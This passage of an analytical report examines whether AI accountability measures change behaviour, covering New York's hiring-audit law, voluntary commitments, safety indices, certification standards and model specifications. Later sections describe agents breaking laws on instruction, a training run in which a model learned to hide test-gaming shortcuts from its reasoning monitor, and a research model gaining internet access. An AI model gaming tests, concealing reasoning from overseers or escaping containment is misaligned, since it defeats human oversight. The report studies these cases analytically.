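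There is better evidence that some employers did break the law. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to post the audit. Withholding audits would also explain why the published results look so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8 for some group. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began, and did not reply when the researchers asked why.

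An employer whose audit shows a bad result has good reason not to publish it, because the published audit would be evidence in a discrimination suit. Such a suit can cost far more than the maximum fine for not publishing, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

Even the published audits are hard to use. Employers often posted each new report at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results, and the city keeps no central archive. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race. In their analysis, tools that appeared to satisfy the four-fifths guideline could often fall short of it, depending on the sex or race of the applicants whose data was missing.

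### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) was responsible for enforcement and relied mostly on complaints. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit or a notice. But a candidate who gets no notice usually doesn't know that a tool was used, so is unlikely to complain.

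In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The state's auditors called the city's telephone hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Several of those could concern one company, and nobody has established a breach, but differences of opinion are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

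Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and never tested whether its intake system was catching them. The low number offers little reassurance, because the hotline may not have worked.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given him more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his strategy as enforcing existing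 laws. More staff should mean better reviews of the audits employers have posted. Employers that posted nothing will be harder to find because the department has no list of who uses a covered tool.

Other states' laws work differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to notify employees when they use it. When the state postponed its rules in June, it had still not decided what the notice must contain. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the law also lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias in discrimination cases. Employers in Connecticut therefore have some reason to test their filters and show the results, whereas in New York the same results might only help the plaintiff.

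### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as security, watermarks and testing by people who try to make the models misbehave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company got a point if the researchers found a document it had published before the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator described.

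The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The 11 companies may still protect their models. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing reports, and it did not concern security. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping a thief. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and blame the design of the commitments, which made nobody responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

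The scope was loose here too. The first version covered only models more powerful than any that existed in July 2023, so a company that never built such a model could comply without doing anything. The version for later signatories instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and most are very large. They may have tested their models and written about it because they had the staff to do it and customers who wanted it, and they might have done so even without the commitments.

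### Two indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the other 12 companies averaged about 36. The index's team contacted 23 companies, but only seven wrote reports about themselves, and the team wrote reports on another six.

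IBM was also one of the 11 companies with no points for protecting model weights in the White House study. This doesn't contradict its 95 out of 100, because the two scores cover different years and are based on different questions. But the 95 covers many things besides security, so customers couldn't infer from it that IBM had explained its security.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade nine companies on their safety practices. In the July 2026 edition, no company scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

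The grades differ a lot by subject. Companies did best on sharing information, where the top grade was a B+ and no company failed. On existential safety, which is about preparing for AI that people might lose control of, the top grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. Companies can also improve most easily on information sharing, by writing things down and publishing them. In an index that relies mainly on documents, a good account of safety work will always earn credit more easily than the work itself, and companies that want better grades will probably realise this. The grades are also the experts' judgements, and a different panel might have given higher or lower ones.

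### A promise that the company could change

Leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development.

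Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy on 24 February. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer commits the company to pause on its own. It instead has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports, along with recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

The company gave two reasons, heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. This argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone removes only the risk from its own next model and may lose influence over how the others behave.

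The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and a promise to pause matters mostly when pausing would hurt the company that made it. Whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise depends largely on what a pause would have achieved. The loss is larger if a pause would have pushed governments or other companies to act than if competitors would simply have taken Anthropic's customers. Nobody has tried such a pause, so both sides are guessing.

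The safety index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

These changes make measures of compliance less informative. Anthropic had issued three further versions of its policy by the end of May, and a company that always follows its current version complies fully, whatever that version requires. A researcher would have to compare the versions to notice that the requirements had changed.

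Some of these frameworks now have legal weight because, as GovAI notes, they served as a model for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. A developer may still change its framework, even to weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

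### What a certificate involves

An outside auditor who certifies an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 usually starts with the organisation's own documents, such as its AI policy, risk assessments and list of chosen controls. The auditor then interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people do what the documents describe. Shorter audits follow every year, with a full audit every third year.

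If the employer with the hiring filter applied for a certificate, the auditor would check that somebody had assessed the filter's effects on applicants, that a named manager was responsible for it and that internal audits had looked at it. The employer might well pass if the records showed that the manager had seen the ratio of 0.67 and accepted it under the company's own criteria. It would be more likely to fail if nobody had calculated the ratio, because certification is good at finding that kind of neglect.

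Sampling also limits what an audit can detect. If 4 of a company's 40 AI systems lack an impact assessment, an auditor who picks 5 systems at random has a 57% chance of missing all 4. With a sample of 10, the chance is still 30%. A good auditor would pick the riskiest systems rather than a random sample, but would need to know enough about AI to recognise them.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to ensure that organisations do what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It adds requirements for the companies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, on top of the general rules for certifying management systems. IEC (2025) says it is meant to support the "competence, consistency and reliability" of these certifiers, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) says that a new certification market needs specific criteria for the competence of their staff. *New international standard sets rules for auditing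 AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as the areas where AI poses special problems. An experienced factory auditor may not notice, for instance, that a company tested its filter on the same applications it used for training. ISO/IEC 42006 appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, and until then certifiers could work without the extra requirements.

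Certified organisations may well behave better than others, but comparing the two groups wouldn't show that certification was the cause. An organisation with tidy records is cheaper to certify, so certified organisations would probably look better even if the audit changed nothing. A fairer test would follow organisations before and after their first audit, and compare them with similar ones still waiting for theirs.

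### What makes organisations comply

The four arrangements differ in who decides what they cover, who checks, what the public sees and what a breach costs.

| | Who decides what it covers | Who checks | What the public sees | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In practice, the employer | An auditor whom the employer or vendor pays, and the city | A summary on the employer's website | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |
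| White House commitments | The company | Nobody officially | Mostly what the company chooses | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's framework | The company | The company and outside reviewers | The policy and risk reports, with redactions | Bad publicity, and possibly a fine in California |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation | A certifier whom the organisation pays | Usually only the certificate | Loss of the certificate |

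No study of these arrangements changed one feature and held the others constant, so the evidence doesn't show which matters most. Scope seems the best place to start, though, because the other features depend on it. A city can't fine an employer without showing that the requirements cover it, and an auditor never sees a tool the employer has decided to leave out.

A fairly cheap remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with reasons. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and an inspector could check a sample of the statements. Providers that claim an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules already have to do something similar. They can still give bad reasons, but the authorities know who they are and can question them.

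There is good experimental evidence on outside checks from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues, cited by Wright and colleagues, found that these auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

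Bias auditors usually have to rely on data from the employer or the vendor, and nobody can take a second sample to check their results, as they could with pollution from a chimney. Still, the problem is similar enough that an independent payer and repeat checks would be worth trying for hiring tools. Both measures would also suit ISO/IEC 42001 certification, where the client chooses the certifier and can look for a more lenient one next time.

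Publishing audit results helps if outsiders can find them and the organisation doesn't make its position worse by being honest. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format, which would deal with lost and overwritten reports but not with an employer that withholds a bad audit. That employer might be more willing to file the audit with a regulator in confidence, though applicants would then learn nothing from it. It might also be more willing to publish the audit if, as in Connecticut, a court could count the testing in its favour.

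How well a penalty deters depends on the chance of getting caught as much as on its size. If an employer has a 1% chance per year of being caught, even the maximum fine of $547,500 has an expected cost of about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit. A 20% chance would raise that cost to nearly $110,000. Given the city's enforcement record in the first two years, an employer could reasonably have assumed its chance was closer to 1%.

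## Do systems behave differently because of the requirements?

Some AI products improved after outsiders tested them and published the results, but there is much less evidence that a written requirement on its own changes how a system behaves. A requirement can help people only by leading to a series of other changes. For example, New York's hiring law might lead an employer to test its filter, the test might lead the vendor to stop penalising employment gaps, and more people in group B might then get interviews. Counts of published audits are evidence only about the employer's step.

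| Step | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation changes | An employer starts testing its filter | Records from before and after, and from similar employers outside the law |
| The system changes | The vendor alters the scoring | The same tests on the old and new versions, with cases the vendor has not seen |
| The outcome changes | More people in group B get interviews | Figures on applicants, compared with employers whose filters did not change |

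The effect shrinks at each step. If 60% of employers start testing, half of those get the filter changed, and half of the changes help, applicants benefit at only 15% of employers. A study that looked only at who got interviews could easily miss an effect this small. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a company that has already fixed its filter may adopt a standard because it has good results to show.

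### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The clearest case of systems changing is from 2018, and no law required the changes. A study called Gender Shades had tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their results privately in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

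*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018, along with products from two companies that the first study had left out. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
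| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The audit probably contributed to the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, and errors fell most for darker-skinned women, for whom the audit had found the worst results.

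The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested them in 2017. They might have started with higher error rates and improved just as fast. But to match even the smallest of the three improvements, Amazon would have had to start above 14% and Kairos above 12%, both worse than any of the audited companies, which is possible but not very likely. Kairos is also an imperfect comparison because it had responded publicly to the first study and may already have been working on the problem.

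The test shows only that the products got better at classifying people's sex in one set of photographs. The companies did not have the set, but the original paper explained how to rebuild it, so they could have tuned their products to a very similar one. In 2019 NIST tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Progress in classifying sex therefore does not imply progress in matching faces, which matters more to someone the police might arrest by mistake.

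The researchers also didn't measure what happened to people outside the test. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling such products to US police, at least for a time. This happened during nationwide protests over racial justice, so it's hard to tell how much the audit contributed. One remedy also did some harm, because IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr without asking the people in them.

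The audit differed from New York's law in ways that probably helped. The auditors chose the products, paid for the tests and published every result, whereas an employer under the New York law can withhold a bad one. The auditors also named several competitors at once, so each company could see that its rivals had a reason to improve.

### A code of ethics on its own

In an experiment from the same year, a written code of ethics had no detectable effect. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas. About half, chosen at random, read the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. The others read only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical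 standards.

The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 decisions. In a case modelled on Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code said they would write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 without it. Dropping the students who had barely looked at the code made no difference.

However, the groups were small. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on a single decision only if the code changed the answers of roughly 27% of the professionals, or 35% of the students. It would probably have missed an effect half that size, which would still be well worth having. The control group had also read about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. Other experiments, mostly in business settings, have found that codes reduce unethical choices.

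Knowing the consequences of misconduct might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, but they also knew that the scandal had cost the company billions. The code of ethics didn't mention anyone who would check the developers' work or any consequences they would face, so by Bovens's definition it was not an accountability arrangement.

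### Management standards in other industries

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are too new for long-term studies, but they resemble older standards that researchers have studied for decades. Those studies found mixed and mostly modest effects.

David Levine and Michael Toffel's 2010 paper *Quality Management and Job Quality* compared companies that had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with companies that had not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) examined more than 3,000 large sources of air pollution in the US and found that sites certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than the others.

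In a 2000 paper, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside checks or penalties, so a company with a poor record could join to improve its reputation without changing its practices.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, better firms may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose factories that later seek a safety certificate start with 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, while the others start with 6, and both rates then fall by 0.5 for unrelated reasons. Someone comparing the final rates of 3.5 and 5.5 might conclude that the certificate prevented 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, when it prevented none. Research on the safety standard OHSAS 18001 suggests that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, although certification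 also seems to have made them safer.

Researchers try to correct for this by matching each certified firm with a similar uncertified one. They can match on size, industry and past injuries, but not easily on whether a firm has just hired a manager who would have improved safety without the certificate.

Random assignment solves the problem, and California's workplace safety agency picks some of its inspections at random. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of certificates, and like the study of randomly assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat, it concerns public enforcement of rules. For AI, it suggests that a good inspector may matter more than a good management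 standard, though injuries are easier to count than a triage model's mistakes.

### Rules written for a model

Developers also write requirements for the models themselves in a *model specification*, a document that describes how the models should behave, for instance when a user asks for medical advice or when two instructions conflict. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with part of the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should give their specification to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI.

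*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It turned 118 statements from these documents into 2,360 prompts and used models to judge whether each answer complied. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's model complied with Anthropic's document in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's with its own in 76% and Google's in 64%.

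These figures don't show how often users would encounter a violation, because the researchers chose prompts of varying difficulty and the judges made some odd decisions. Judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a person's life, because OpenAI's document asks models not to give emergency advice that could hurt someone if it is wrong. Google's document was a set of rules for an experimental chatbot from 2022, and it is unclear whether the company still applies them.

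A high score does not prove that the document caused the behaviour, either. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did, though Anthropic presumably didn't train them on it. Most of these documents call for honesty and care, which developers want anyway. Compliance with a more arbitrary rule is better evidence. OpenAI's specification says that refusals should usually be one sentence long and never preachy. OpenAI's models mostly complied, while most other companies' models, including Anthropic's, did poorly. Because the rule is unusual, this difference suggests that the rule, or the training that went with it, had an effect.

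OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), using 596 prompts that cover every part of the specification that deals with text. In one prompt, a business tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. The older model GPT-4o complied with the specification on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

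Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the rise to changes OpenAI made to the specification after training the older models, so GPT-4o lost marks for breaking rules that didn't exist when OpenAI built it. They also believe the models really did improve, which is plausible, but the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the top score and may have given higher scores to answers like its own. With 596 prompts, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the small drop from 89% to 87% may be chance. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

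Some failures come from the rules and not from the model. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes tests of models from different developers on scenarios that force a choice between two values, such as honesty and kindness. Many of the cases in which the models disagreed strongly were traced to places where OpenAI's specification was unclear or contradicted itself. A developer cannot train a model to follow two rules that demand opposite things, so the useful response is to repair the specification.

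### Telling a model to obey the law

A hospital or employer that buys a model usually can't retrain it but can write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The simplest way to pass on a legal requirement is to put it in the system prompt.

In 2026, the Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, tested whether legal requirements change how AI agents behave. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes simulated European businesses where agents would break the AI Act or the GDPR by following their instructions. In one scenario, an executive asks an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. Without further guidance, the agents stayed within the law in 31% of runs on average. Aithos then told them which jurisdiction they were in,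 gave them the text of the law, and showed them examples of breaches. Average compliance rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

This is close to a proper experiment because only the prompt changed, not the models or scenarios. The 13-point rise is good evidence that a written rule can change what a system does. But the rise is small, given that the examples of breaches came from the test scenarios themselves, so the agents had effectively seen the answers.

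The title is misleading, though. As one reader commented, the agents didn't break the law unprompted; someone in each scenario had also told them to. Another reader replied that this happens in real companies, where the legal department may write the system prompt and the marketing department the daily instructions. Both are right. The test measures which instruction an agent follows when two conflict, and an agent without conflicting instructions would presumably obey the law far more often.

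Aithos also checked the agents against their makers' usage policies. Breaches ranged from 2% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3. Most of these policies are addressed to customers and don't commit the company to anything about the model's behavior, so a breach often means only that the company left enforcement to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with real specifications, had the fewest breaches. That fits the idea that specifications work, but both companies also spend heavily on safety training and might have done well without publishing specifications.

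The wider research on system prompts is contradictory. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and sorted their claims under eight goals, such as performance, stability and security. For every goal, some papers reported that system prompts help and others that they fail. For example, models may lose track of an instruction in a long conversation, and some follow low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones. The review does not estimate how often these failures happen, and newer models may do better.

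Neumann and colleagues worry about a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle but the model does something else. For instance, a US executive order of July 2025 requires AI models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral, and lets vendors disclose the system prompt as evidence of neutrality. A vendor could disclose a prompt containing "be neutral" without anyone measuring whether the answers are neutral. The EU's Code is better in this respect because it gives the prompt to the model's evaluators, but it doesn't require a record of later changes to it.

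### When only the measure changes

A requirement always applies to something that people can check, and the easiest way to satisfy it may be to change only what they check. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. The cars passed but emitted more than the law allowed on the road.

A company can honestly report a lower error rate than outside researchers find. After the face analysis audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the faces on which its product was at least 99% confident. A company can defend that choice because a customer might ignore uncertain results, but it excludes many of the faces the product is most likely to get wrong.

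In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan points out that a developer under public pressure could rewrite its specification without changing the model. He wants developers to report how well their models adhere to each part of the specification, but acknowledges that this could make specifications worse. A company that has to publish its failures may drop difficult rules or make them vaguer, and a vague rule such as "be appropriately careful" is very easy to pass.

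An AI system can also learn to satisfy the measure without anyone intending it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch models that cheat, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

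The penalty had partly taught the model to leave the shortcuts out of its reasoning, which made the remaining ones harder to catch. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The evidence comes from a single training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, but the mechanism is simple enough that other developers should expect the same problem.

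A law requiring models to show no sign of deception in their reasoning could have the same result if developers trained against the test. It would be safer to require developers to keep the reasoning readable, and to check conduct by other means, such as comparing what an agent did with what it reported.

### Changes after an incident

OpenAI changed how it trains models in the autumn of 2026, and the main cause seems to have been a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons why the company slowed some of its work in August, a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. A written threshold therefore played some part in the August decision, although OpenAI had written it and could have changed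 it.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this case the requirement came after the incident that made it seem necessary.

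OpenAI announced in October that it would train its frontier models offline, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Under the arrangements described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

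These technical changes go further than anything OpenAI had been asked to do under the voluntary commitments or the published standards. They limit what a model can reach but don't make it less inclined to try to reach more. An agent can issue many commands in 35 seconds, so the halt order limits damage more than it prevents it.

An incident has advantages over a standard in prompting change. It is specific, nobody can argue that it falls outside the scope, and the people who have to respond have just seen what can go wrong. But something has to go wrong first, and a company may fix that problem and neglect the next one, whereas a good standard would make it look for problems that have not yet occurred.

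### How to measure an effect

The effects of the newest laws are hard to study. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare systems before and after. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 already apply to the leading developers, but these companies sell the same models almost everywhere and replace them every few months. If a model improves after a law takes effect, the law is only one of many possible reasons, and there is no similar group of developers outside the law to compare against.

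Documents are also poor evidence of whether systems behave differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under the AI Act, so the law has clearly affected what the company writes. According to the document, OpenAI will keep using its older Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks. Finding out whether the law also changed how the models behave would require testing them.

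Researchers could study the AI Act's effects by testing hiring filters and triage models every few months, starting now and continuing after the duties begin. Systems already on sale by December 2027 are mostly exempt, so they could serve as a comparison group. The comparison would be biased, however, because providers with weak systems have the most reason to rush to release them before the deadline.

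Inspecting New York's hiring filters in random order would give a clearer answer. The city cannot inspect every filter at once, so it could choose by lottery which to inspect this year and inspect the rest next year. For a year, the inspected and uninspected groups would otherwise differ only by chance. Researchers would send the same invented applications to every filter before and after the first year's inspections, without telling vendors which applications were invented, so that vendors couldn't tune their products to the test.

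Researchers would also need to measure each step separately. They could ask employers whether anyone now reviews the impact ratio, check whether the vendor has released a new version, have the system score the invented applications, and look at who gets interviews. If employers started holding reviews but the scores stayed the same, the problem would be that the reviews weren't changing the system, and more inspections of paperwork wouldn't help.

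*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers a different kind of trial, in which researchers give only some people access to AI, but much of its advice applies here. One problem it discusses is interference between the groups. If a single vendor supplies 50 employers and changes its filter after one inspection, all 50 get the new version, including those in the comparison group. The lottery should therefore assign vendors, not individual employers, to the groups. Researchers should also record which version they tested and publish their analysis plan before they see the results.

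The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of filters have an impact ratio below 0.8 and inspections would reduce this to 25%. Researchers would need about 150 filters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The guidelines recommend a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require about 250 filters in each group. New York may not have that many independent vendors, so researchers would do better to include several cities or to compare each filter's ratio with its own earlier value, which requires fewer filters.

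For model specifications, a developer could run the experiment alone. It could train two copies of a small model that differ only in whether the training includes a particular rule, and give both the same unseen prompts. The difference in their behavior would be the effect of the rule. The developer would have to score what each copy did as well as what it wrote about its actions, to catch a model that has learned only to look compliant.
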